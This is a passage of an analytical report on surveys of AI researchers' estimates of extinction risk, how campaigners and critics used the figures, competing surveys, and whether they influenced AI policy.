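The 2023 survey strengthened the version in the talk the most. The sample behind it was now four times as large and came from six publication venues instead of two, yet the share hardly changed. The margin of error fell from about eight percentage points to four. The television version had started with the best evidence, but an updated version would have had to say "nearly four in ten".

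By then the claim had spread well beyond Harris and Raskin. One critique, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, found it on the Center for Humane Technology's website and in a Time article by Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The critique's figure of 4% for the response rate is unfair because AI Impacts showed the question to only some respondents. Its complaint about the small sample was reasonable in 2023 but is much weaker now.

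### The figures and the demands

Harris and Raskin asked only that companies slow the public release of large language models, which they said was "not about stopping the research". Most of the talk concerned harms short of extinction, and they told the audience they had not come to discuss a takeover by superhuman AI. In one example, Raskin posed as a 13-year-old girl on Snapchat, and the app's chatbot responded cheerfully to her plans for a trip with a man 18 years older. They based their case for slower releases on what had happened with social media and used the extinction figure as an illustration.

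In the essay, Harari and colleagues compared AI with medicines, which companies must test before selling, and called on world leaders to "buy time" to modernise institutions. Fortune (2023) reported on the essay the same day and led with its demand that the race for market share should not determine how fast AI is deployed.

In March 2023, Grace (2023) published a chart of every answer to the general question in AI Impacts' 2022 survey. It showed that the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance had risen from 3% in 2016 to 9%. In the comments, one reader suggested that a news article about the results could rally support for restrictions, and another called for a global moratorium on research into artificial general intelligence. Grace did not call for either measure in the post.

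PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful systems, has used the 2023 survey more than any other group. Its *Polls and surveys* page gives the researchers' average estimate as "between 14 and 19.4%". These are the means for the direct questions, and the page omits the medians of 5% to 10%. Just above, it gives a mean of 14% for 2022, which comes from the general question. The mean for the general question fell from 2022 to 2023, and the means for the direct questions hardly changed, but a reader comparing the page's figures would conclude that researchers had become more worried.

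PauseAI's other page on the subject, *List of p(doom) values*, presents the researchers' figure more carefully, labelling it as a mean and adding the medians. It ranks the figure among individuals' estimates and other risks, a little below one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette and above a year of weekly BASE jumping. The page ends by inviting readers to join PauseAI "however high your p(doom) is", which suggests that the group's demand does not depend on the survey's estimate.

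The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a stronger demand and uses an older figure. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to the book, opens with the 48% of respondents to the 2022 survey who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The supplement quotes a remark from 2025, so it was written after the 2023 survey's figure of 38% had been available for about a year. The newer figure comes from a larger sample but is ten points lower. The writers would reach the same conclusion with either figure, since they think even a 5% chance of killing everyone would more than justify shutting down the entire field.

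ControlAI, which works more closely with legislators, argues for a ban on superintelligence without citing the survey. On its home page, it reports that it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in four countries and won the support of over 100 in Britain. Neither that page nor ControlAI's *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk* gives any survey figure for researchers. Both rely on well-known experts and on the Statement on AI Risk, which ControlAI restates more strongly as a claim that AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". The campaign's endorsers on the home page include Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute.

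ControlAI's policy papers follow the same pattern. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), written for the Bletchley Park summit, cited the statement, warnings from Hinton and Bengio, and an estimate of 10% to 25% by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as evidence of the danger. It proposed a single international project for the most advanced AI and a worldwide cap of 10^24 operations on the computing power used to train any other system. That was a hundredth of the threshold at which California's SB 1047 would have required safety plans. ControlAI's later plan, *A Narrow Path*, begins by "assuming extinction risk from AI" and discusses how to deal with it for at least 20 years.

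| Campaign material | Figure for the risk | Survey | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and Raskin | Half of researchers give at least 10% | 2022 | Slower public release of language models |
| Harari and colleagues | Half of researchers give at least 10% | 2022 | Safety checks and time to adapt institutions |
| Miotti and Wasil | One company head's 10% to 25% | None in the case for the danger | A cap on computing power and one international project |
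| PauseAI | Means of 14% to 19.4% | 2023, beside 2022 | A pause |
| If Anyone Builds It | 48% of researchers give at least 10% | 2022 | An end to the whole field |
| ControlAI | None | None | A ban on superintelligence |

The aeroplane comparison reappeared in September 2026, without the survey. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His former colleague Evan Hubinger backed him, putting the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compared this to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Hubinger's estimate fits the comparison better than a survey does, because he leads a safety team at a company that builds the technology, but it is the judgement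 of one researcher rather than hundreds.

### Whether the respondents are the right experts

Written out in full, the argument from the survey has four steps:

1. Experts give AI a substantial chance of causing human extinction or something similar.
2. The harm would be extreme and permanent.
3. Society refuses to accept far smaller risks from aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors.
4. Governments should therefore regulate AI strictly or pause its development.

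The aeroplane comparison depends on who counts as an expert. In it, the people giving the warning built the aeroplane. AI Impacts surveyed authors from across the field, many of whom have nothing to do with the most powerful systems. One commenter on Grace's 2023 post likened machine learning researchers to "all of aeronautical engineering and also some physicists studying fluid dynamics". Such researchers understand the technology in general, but a warning about a particular system would carry more weight from someone who had examined it.

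In the 2023 survey, only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered this a bigger problem than the low response rate. In the discussion below Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), he wrote that typical researchers had not thought very seriously about AI's effects but intuitively found a range of bad outcomes plausible.

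Campaigners can reply that more thought does not seem to reduce researchers' worry. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about the risks gave them higher probabilities. This is only weak support, because people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject, but it does count against the idea that researchers would stop worrying if they studied the risks.

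The aeroplane comparison would still hold if worried researchers had been much more likely to answer the survey. Christiano considered a case in which they were three times as likely to reply as the rest. The true share giving at least a 10% chance would then be about 20%, not 40%, but few people would board an aeroplane that a fifth of its engineers distrusted this much. He thought so strong a bias implausible and suggested a true figure between 30% and 50%.

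### A guess and an accident rate

The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa objected to the comparison soon after the New York Times essay appeared. He wrote that flight safety rests on well-understood physics and plenty of data, while the estimates for AI were "just made-up numbers". He added that AI experts benefit when people think their technology is powerful, whereas airlines gain nothing by calling flying risky. Hubinger's warning, which came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, drew the same suspicion.

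An aeroplane's 10% risk applies to one flight, but the survey's question about loss of control had no time limit. PauseAI's list also compares risks over different periods, since its figure for shark attacks is yearly.

People may also give a number like 5% when they mean something far smaller. Karger and colleagues, whose 2023 study Grace and colleagues discuss, found that college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI fell almost a million-fold when the question included examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. AI Impacts replies that someone who meant a tiny fraction of 1% would naturally enter 0% or 1%. It adds that many respondents gave much more than 5%, and it would be odd if they all meant minuscule chances. These are good reasons to think the answers reflect what researchers believe, but they don't show that the beliefs are accurate.

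The best answer to Giansiracusa is that engineers' doubts would ground a new aircraft before there was any data on its crashes, and the manufacturer would have to show that it was safe. Miotti and Wasil make this burden of proof their central principle. They argue that AI companies should meet the same standard of proof as other high-risk industries, which would make a lack of data a reason for caution.

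If the burden of proof lies with the company, the exact percentage hardly matters. Forecasters with strong records in the study by Karger and colleagues gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a median probability of only 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, but no regulator would license an airliner with that chance of crashing. *If Anyone Builds It* argues similarly that nobody's estimate is likely to be close to reality, but that the numbers show experts are reporting an emergency. Axios noted that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but if an engineer were that uncertain about an aircraft, that would be a good reason not to fly in it.

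A forecast about AI also depends on what people do in response, which is why If Anyone Builds It objects to single probabilities. Joep Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, says on the group's list that the 60% chance he gives to avoiding doom consists largely of "we can pause". The survey did not tell respondents what to assume about regulation. Someone who answered 5% may have been counting on governments to act, in which case their answer does not support leaving AI unregulated.

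The comparison with boarding a plane is weakest on benefits, because a passenger who stays at the gate loses a journey, while a society that delays AI may lose new medicines and much else. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave an extremely good long-run outcome a median probability of 10%, twice the figure for an extremely bad one. Harari and colleagues answer that the height of the "skyscraper of benefits" is irrelevant if its foundation collapses. This is persuasive if the choice is between extinction and survival, but less so if it is between building AI now and building it later, because some people would die before the new medicines arrived.

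### What the respondents wanted done

Campaigners have used much the same figures to support both slower product launches and the end of an entire field. A reader who accepts that the danger is serious still has to choose between such policies, and the probabilities don't show which is better.

The respondents' views fit some of the campaigners' demands better than others. Most wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. The closest match in Miotti and Wasil's plan is their international project, which would study how to control advanced systems. A pause has much less support. Slightly more respondents wanted faster progress than wanted slower progress, and only 5% chose "much slower", the option nearest to a pause.

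A common argument against slowing down is that rivals, especially in China, would take the lead. Campaigners can't easily use that concern to explain why some researchers preferred faster progress, because AI Impacts told respondents to that question to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

PauseAI reports that 86% of respondents consider the control problem important. That total must include people who called it only moderately important, since 54% called it very important or one of the most important problems in the field. AI Impacts had presented the problem by describing an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

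Campaigners can argue that researchers are the right people to estimate the danger of AI, but that the public should decide how much of it to accept. PauseAI's page of polls takes this approach. It cites researchers mainly on the size of the danger and the public on the remedy, including a YouGov poll in which 72% of Americans wanted AI to slow down and 8% wanted it to speed up. The argument is fair, since AI researchers have no special authority over how much risk everyone else should bear, and many have careers that depend on progress in AI. But it relies on the public's support for a pause, because the researchers who estimated the danger were closely divided over whether to slow down at all.

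## Objections and competing surveys in the policy debate

Some critics of the extinction figures have disputed how many people answered the questions, but the more serious objections are about what AI Impacts asked and whether AI researchers can answer it. Critics can also cite rival surveys. The most widely repeated claim from these is that only 3% of AI researchers worry about human extinction, which slightly misstates the survey's finding.

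### Whether the questions planted the worry

Soon after AI Impacts released its results, Scientific American collected objections from several researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was invited to take the survey but declined after reading the questions. He said many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that somebody would eventually build HLMI, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

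The objection that respondents were told to assume HLMI would exist applies to only one of the four questions on catastrophe, the general one. The three direct questions did not require that assumption, yet their mean answers were higher. The comparison is imperfect because the general question also made respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, some of them good, which may have lowered the figure for the worst one.

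AI Impacts responds to such criticism mainly by pointing to the similarity of the results. The four wordings produced medians of 5%, 5%, 5% and 10%, so the headline figure does not depend on a single phrase. But all four mention human extinction, so comparing them cannot show what researchers would have said if nobody had brought it up. AI Impacts also points out that half of the respondents considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. Comparing the two halves' answers would better test Dietterich's objection.

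Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. Van Erven told Scientific American that the questions encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that such vague ideas served as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. But more specific questions would not necessarily have produced lower estimates. The only extinction question that named a cause, human inability to control AI, had the highest median.

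Critics are also suspicious of AI Impacts' funding, because several of its funders, including Open Philanthropy, promote effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to human survival. Grace replied in AI Impacts' FAQ that money for this kind of work had been easy to find, which left little reason to please anyone, and that much of it was paid to respondents to reduce bias. This reasonably answers the suspicion that AI Impacts slanted its results, but not the milder point that people who care about extinction are more likely to ask about it. Grace accepts the emphasis, and told Scientific American that the subject deserved "at least one survey", though not to the exclusion of everything else.

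Other objections concern the sample. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Among the people it did invite, known differences in response rates skew the results in different directions. According to AI Impacts, women responded at about 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate and gave higher median probabilities of an extinction-level outcome.

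A few researchers have declined to take part because of how others might use the results. In its 2024 survey, AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only 12 out of tens of thousands used it, but two of them wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, including campaigns to slow AI down. AI Impacts doubts that even a tenth of those who decline have such motives.

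### Whether AI researchers can forecast

Dietterich also objected that most respondents had probably not done a careful risk analysis, and that nobody had asked them to justify their answers. After Hubinger published his estimate of more than 10%, the journalist Amanda Shendruk made a broader version of this argument in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), calling such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Like Giansiracusa, Shendruk objected that such estimates are not based on data.

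Shendruk quoted the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that people forecasting this risk have no special knowledge, evidence or models that make their guesses more credible than anyone else's. Shendruk also quoted the 2023 survey's warning that its respondents did not seem to be accurate forecasters.

Grace and colleagues accept much of this, but AI Impacts notes that a group's combined judgement can be good even when its members' individual judgements are poor. Shendruk disagrees, arguing that combining baseless numbers produces only "a single baseless number".

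The disagreement is about whether the individual answers contain any information. Averaging will cancel out many of the researchers' mistakes if some answers are too high and others too low, but not if the researchers have all absorbed the same mistaken ideas. Anyone can eventually check forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do by 2028, but nobody can check forecasts of extinction in the same way, and a good record on capabilities would not guarantee a good answer about extinction.

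The two sides are closer on how governments should respond to what they don't know. Dietterich wants funding for research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit, and Grace would also often put dedicated analysis first. They disagree mainly about whether the survey is a useful reason to begin that work.

### The same figures as an argument for calm

Sceptics who trust the survey can find reassurance in it, as some news outlets did when the results came out. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, the combined forecast did not reach a 50% chance of FAOL until 2116, and the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at about 5%.

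Each figure supports a weaker conclusion than it first appears to. For example, a researcher who gave a 60% chance to good outcomes, 20% to neutral ones and 20% to an extremely bad one would be among the 68% who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

The 2116 date for FAOL could support an argument that regulation can wait. But the same forecast gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, and anyone who bases policy on the 2116 date has to explain why the much earlier date for HLMI is wrong.

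Whether a government can ignore a 5% risk depends on the size of the possible loss and the cost of reducing the risk. A government could not reasonably ignore a 5% chance of losing everything if a cheap precaution were available, though it could reasonably ignore the same chance of a minor loss. The survey does not estimate what any precaution would cost or how well it would work.

It is inconsistent to argue that AI researchers cannot predict the future and then cite their optimism or the late dates they forecast. Shendruk avoids this inconsistency by rejecting low estimates as well as high ones.

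Field's survey of 111 experts measured scepticism more directly. Of the respondents, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least a fifth of the respondents must therefore have thought both that the risks were overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. A politician could misrepresent these respondents by quoting only one of the two views.

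Van Erven and Shendruk argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms that are already happening. Shendruk cites the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 cases of alleged harm or near harm. In one case, criminals used deepfakes of the Canadian prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. Grace replied to the earlier version of this argument that different concerns add up to a stronger case for care. No survey can settle whether attention to one danger reduces attention to another. It apparently did not in the Australian Senate committee's report, which gave far more space to present harms than to catastrophic risk.

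### What the superforecasters said

One way to address the concern that AI researchers are poor forecasters is to survey people with good forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in late 2022 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included AI experts, specialists in other dangers, and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records of predicting world events. In this study, Karger and colleagues found that the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

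The AI experts' figure is fairly close to AI Impacts' median of 5% for the next 100 years, especially since AI Impacts asked about a slightly longer period and included permanent disempowerment. The study therefore provides little evidence that AI Impacts misreported what people in the field believe, but it gives a reason to doubt those beliefs, because people with better forecasting records gave a probability about one-eighth as high.

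People disagree about how much weight that reason deserves. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose outcomes were soon known, and nobody has a record of predicting human extinction. They may also have known less about AI than the AI experts, who in turn may overestimate the importance of the technology they work on. Which group to trust depends on whether general forecasting skill or knowledge of the subject matters more, and the study cannot show that before 2100.

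The participants also disagreed more widely than the medians show. Shendruk reports that answers in nearly every group ran from 0% to about 75%, and that the highest median, 4.75%, came from general experts on existential risk. The participants gave their estimates before OpenAI released GPT-4. Shendruk thinks repeating the exercise would produce only "a fresher hunch", but a government that wanted to use the superforecasters' number would have good reason to ask for a newer one.

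### Where the 3% figure comes from

The claim that only 3% of AI researchers worry about existential risk comes from a survey by a team at University College London (UCL). The team collected the answers in June and July 2024, about nine months after AI Impacts ran its 2023 survey, and published its analysis in March 2026 as *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026).

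In one survey, 3,718 people answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The survey team sorted the replies by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per reply. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, or about 126 replies. The largest categories were malicious use at 10.6%, misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and the effect on jobs at 7.1%.

The result therefore shows how many researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, not how many worried about it at all. Reading it the second way would also imply that only 11% of AI researchers worry about criminals and other malicious users, which is implausible.

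The paper's abstract words the finding fairly carefully, saying that 3% "prioritise" existential risks. Other accounts go further. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the team member who did most of the sorting, answers "Our survey suggests not". Intelligibberish's headline, *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*, is wrong, but the text directly below it gives the correct version, about researchers' "top concern". The article adds that *Nature* also covered the figure in April 2026.

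Karanam concedes that 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group (4.0%) worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values. The categories for disempowerment, advanced AI and general fears about safety add up to 12% of replies at most, and probably less, since some replies belonged to more than one category. That is still a small minority, but the choice of grouping affects the comparison. O'Donovan and colleagues combined four categories of misuse to report that nearly 25% of replies concerned how people use AI, while the well-known figure for existential risk came from a single category.

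### How both results can be true

A researcher could think that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and is almost certain to flood the next election with false information. This researcher would answer 5% if asked for the probability of extinction, but may well name misinformation if asked for one worry. If everyone in the field thought this way, AI Impacts would report a median of 5% and the UCL team would report that nobody put extinction first.

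Conversely, someone who gives extinction a 1% chance may still name it as their greatest worry because nothing else would be as bad. A probability estimate covers only how likely a harm is, while people choosing their greatest worry also consider how severe it would be, how soon it could happen, and perhaps whether their own work contributes to it.

In the UCL survey, 8.8% of replies named misinformation as the greatest worry. In the AI Impacts survey, where people rated eleven scenarios separately, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The samples differed, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap. Most of it must come from asking people to pick one worry instead of rating each in turn.

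For policymakers, the open-ended question is better evidence of what researchers think about unprompted, while asking for a probability is better evidence of whether they dismiss a particular danger. A government choosing which problem to mention first in a speech might prefer the open-ended question. A government deciding whether to prepare for an unlikely disaster needs something closer to the probability estimates, since people rarely name unlikely disasters as their main worry.

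O'Donovan and colleagues think asking for a probability is misguided. They argue that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that its framing "sheds very little light on diversity or uncertainty" and leaves no room for other ideas of risk. The first criticism is close to what Grace and colleagues concede about forecasting. The second is too strong, because AI Impacts published the spread of answers and asked about other concerns, such as deepfakes, inequality and authoritarian control.

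The UCL team recommends that policymakers and researchers work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". The team supports this partly with the 3% figure, but a ranking of worries cannot show that a lower-ranked danger deserves no attention. The team also has to explain why researchers' worries should guide policy if their predictions should not. Karanam answers that the replies show how the people closest to the technology, and most able to steer it, see its risks.

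AI Impacts gives response rates of 15% for its own survey and 4% for the UCL survey, but O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the UCL survey, give 7.6%. Of the 99,516 people they invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey, 5,318 finished it and 4,260 (4%) remained in the final analysis. The 7.6% figure is the fairer comparison because AI Impacts' 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question. The UCL team offered no payment and invited preprint authors, including people who apply AI in other sciences or study its social effects.

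### Surveys with other messages for governments

The UCL survey also asked about matters on which governments can legislate. Two-thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects. Only about a quarter thought that companies should be free to train AI on any publicly available text or images. These results support laws on liability and copyright more directly than the 3% and 5% figures support any policy.

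O'Donovan and colleagues also describe three other surveys. One covered AAAI members' views on the direction of research. In another, the Pew Research Center found that American experts and the public both wanted more regulation, although the experts were more optimistic. In the third, Bao and colleagues grouped scientists by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9% of the scientists, saw both as high, compared with 21.2% of the public.

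The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of experts. The panel's median member expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods for predicting advanced AI. The review also warns that expert surveys may attract too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential, nearly the opposite of the alarmist bias that AI Impacts' critics suspect.

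| Survey | Who answered | Subject | Result | Policy argument it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors at six AI venues | Probability of an extinction-level outcome | Medians of 5% to 10% | Precautions against catastrophe |
| Karger and colleagues | 169 experts and superforecasters | Probability of extinction from AI by 2100 | Medians of 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts | Caution about AI researchers' estimates |
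| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of preprints | Greatest worry about AI | 10.6% malicious use, 3.4% existential risk | Priority for present harms |
| AAAI | 475 members | Route to AGI, and research priorities | 76% thought scaling up current methods unlikely to produce AGI; 77% put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit before pursuing it | Safety standards without an imminent deadline |
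| Pew | 1,013 experts | Effects and governance of AI | Experts and the public both wanted more regulation | General regulation |
| Bao and colleagues | 2,352 scientists | Risks and benefits | 40.9% saw both as high | Rules that preserve the benefits |
| Field | 111 experts | Views on AI safety | 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks; 43% thought the risks overstated | Safety research, or scepticism about alarm |

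Several of these surveys give some support to regulation without mentioning extinction, so a legislator who wants AI rules but finds the 5% figure too speculative can still cite researchers. The surveys give much less guidance on how strict the rules should be or whether development should slow down.

Researchers may have become more cautious about the speed of AI development, but the evidence is hard to compare. In the 2023 survey, about 35% preferred slower progress and 38% preferred faster. In the UCL survey a year later, four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed (Tech Brew, 2025). In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

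A researcher could have given all three of these answers without changing their mind, so the apparent trend may not reflect a change in opinion. Someone happy with the current speed could reject "as quickly as possible", and someone who wanted faster progress in medicine could still want companies to slow down their most powerful models. Campaigners for a pause can cite the newest result as evidence of support among researchers, which the 2023 survey did not provide, but they cannot cite it as proof that researchers have changed their minds.

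AI Impacts' 2024 survey is better suited to detecting such a change because it repeated almost the same questions. In July 2025, a forum user looking for newer evidence of the 5% median posted *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". AI Impacts has since presented them in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The sample is a little over half the size of the 2023 sample, so the estimates are somewhat less precise. Dietterich's objection to the questions still applies, since the wording was largely repeated.

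## Whether the survey changed policy

Campaigners, journalists and a few official advisers quoted AI Impacts' surveys, but these quotations do not show that the figures changed anyone's mind. Better evidence would be a government or legislator changing position after AI Impacts released the 2023 results on 4 January 2024, or a decision-maker naming the survey as a reason or making a recommendation that depended on one of its figures.

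If politicians changed their position after the survey was published in January 2024, that is weak evidence that the survey persuaded them, because much else happened in AI after that date. It is better evidence if they cited the survey as a reason, although politicians tend to give the reasons they think will sound best. The most convincing evidence would be a recommendation that depends on the survey's figure, which anyone can check by removing the figure and seeing whether the argument still works.

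### How officials use research

Scholars usually describe how research is used in policy with terms from Carol Weiss, who worked extensively with the US government on social research. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) summarises her categories. In instrumental use, officials apply findings directly to a decision. In conceptual use, the findings change how officials understand a problem. In tactical use, people cite research to support or attack a proposal, usually after they have taken a side. Citing a survey figure is instrumental use if the figure serves as a premise, and usually tactical use if it only illustrates an argument.

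Weiss thought that research rarely decided a policy directly. According to AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, she listed in a 1979 article the conditions that must all be met for this to happen. Officials must face a well-defined decision that depends at least partly on information. The findings must be clear-cut, fit the available choices, reach officials while they are deciding, and not conflict with strong political interests.

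The 2023 survey meets few of these conditions. Its respondents disagreed widely, and its results came out after several of the most important decisions. It also didn't fit the choices governments faced. An official deciding whether AI companies should have to publish safety plans would probably give the same answer whether the risk of extinction was 5% or 10%.

Weiss expected conceptual use to be more common. Carrie Conaway, who has spent her career connecting research with policy, quotes an earlier article in which Weiss wrote that officials use research mainly "to orient themselves to problems". The political scientist William Gormley, quoted by the National Research Council, was more sceptical. He thought officials who use science are more likely to be justifying an opinion they already hold than adopting a new one.

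The council argues that justification has some value because opponents find it harder to ignore an argument backed by evidence. It also warns that the categories are hard to tell apart in practice, and that officials may be unable to say how a piece of research affected them. Outsiders have to rely on dates, stated reasons and the structure of arguments.

### Decisions before and after the results

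The dates alone rule out any influence on the best-known decisions of 2023.

| Date | Event | Could the 2023 results have influenced it? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | No, the survey had not begun |
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order on AI | No, the survey had closed six days earlier |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit | No, the British government's paper used the 2022 survey |
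| December 2023 | Political agreement on the EU's AI Act | No, the results came out the next month |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | Hardly, as negotiators had already settled its main terms |
| September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Yes, but he rejected the stricter rules |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order | Yes, but he removed a set of precautions |
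| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Yes, but the bill drew on a state working group |

If there was any influence in 2023, the policy debate may have affected respondents' answers, rather than the survey affecting policy. In the journal article, Grace and colleagues write that the survey followed an eventful year in which two open letters on AI safety attracted wide publicity and governments began to consider regulation. But the results give little sign that the debate made respondents more worried. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome did not change from 2022, and the mean fell.

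The American federal government changed its position after the survey's results came out. Trump revoked Biden's order, the opposite of what someone alarmed by the survey would have wanted, and his administration made American leadership in AI the priority. Officials may never have considered the survey, so these changes don't show that they read it and rejected it.

Newsom objected that California's SB 1047 selected AI models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. The survey did not cover that issue. The legislative committees that analysed SB 1047 and SB 53 did not cite the survey, so their arguments did not rely on its figures. A full search of the laws, executive orders and veto messages from these years might find a citation, but a passing mention would not show that the survey had changed a decision.

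The aeroplane comparison comes closest to using a survey figure as a premise, because it requires a probability to compare with the risk of a crash. But its most famous versions used figures from the 2022 survey.

### Whether repeated surveys made the subject respectable

The survey's most plausible influence on policy is less direct. Weiss argued that research often works by slowly changing what officials and the interested public take for granted, a process she called enlightenment. AI Impacts had been asking researchers since 2016 how likely extremely bad outcomes were, and the median answer stayed at 5%. Grace and colleagues conclude that concern about existential risk is "not limited to a small number of experts". A minister could come to believe this without remembering the figure or its source, and become more willing to discuss human extinction in public.

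The surveys may have influenced policy, but the timing makes the 2022 survey a more likely influence than the 2023 one. The 2022 figures appeared in the New York Times in March 2023 and in a British government discussion paper that October. In November, the governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration accepted that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Governments had already agreed to discuss the subject by the time the 2023 results came out, so the new figures could do little more than support that decision.

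The Statement on AI Risk is a strong rival explanation for officials' confidence in raising the subject. In its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, the Center for AI Safety explained that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks of AI, and that it intended the short statement to overcome this. Officials then quoted the statement repeatedly. When opponents of SB 1047 dismissed the danger as fiction, the California Senate committee's staff answered by citing the statement and naming famous scientists. They did not mention the surveys, although this would have been an obvious place to do so if the surveys had given officials their confidence.

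The lack of citations doesn't rule out that the surveys had influence, because people rarely cite a source for an idea that has become common knowledge. But this also makes the claim of influence hard to test. Any official who takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously could be counted as an example, whether or not the surveys affected that official's view.

The surveys may also have mattered because their results did not strengthen the sceptics' case. If the median in 2023 had been 0.1%, opponents of regulation would surely have quoted it, and the signatories of the statement would have looked like a fringe group. This kind of influence would not show up in official documents.

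The National Research Council quotes Weiss's warning that ideas gaining influence slowly are often oversimplified or wrong, so the process can resemble "endarkenment". The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction fits that description, because it spread without mention of the small sample or the exact question behind it.

Studies of policymakers could help, but there are few. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of local officials from 2022 and 2023, before the new results were available. It identifies only one earlier study of American policymakers' views on AI, which surveyed 690 local officials and focused on the adoption of technologies such as autonomous vehicles and surgery. Neither study can show what members of Congress or national officials thought of AI Impacts' figures. A memoir or interview in which an official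 credited the survey would be more direct evidence, though Gormley's warning about justification would apply to that too.

### Experiments on expert warnings

Researchers have tested whether warnings about AI change public opinion. The experiment that most closely matches the survey's forecasts is by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, and its abstract appears in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups each read a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060) for the arrival of AI capable of replacing workers in many professions, and a control group read no date. All participants then gave their views on job losses and on policies such as a universal basic income, retraining and limits on automation.

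The nearer dates did not generally make people more worried or more supportive of these policies. Menon and Zhang found that the three groups that had read a date were, when combined, more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than the control group, but their policy preferences did not differ. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 version significantly increased worry about job loss. The researchers suggested people may have found the distant date more believable.

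That result gives some reason to doubt that the survey's earlier forecast created political pressure. The survey moved the 50% date for HLMI from 2060 to 2047. In the experiment, a much larger shift, from 2060 to 2030, did not increase support for government action. But the participants read only a short text about jobs. A warning about extinction, or a briefing for someone with the power to act on it, might have a different effect.

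The evidence on warnings about extinction is mixed. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, in which existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group and messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. A politician seeking voters' support would therefore have little reason to start with the survey's median estimate of the risk of extinction.

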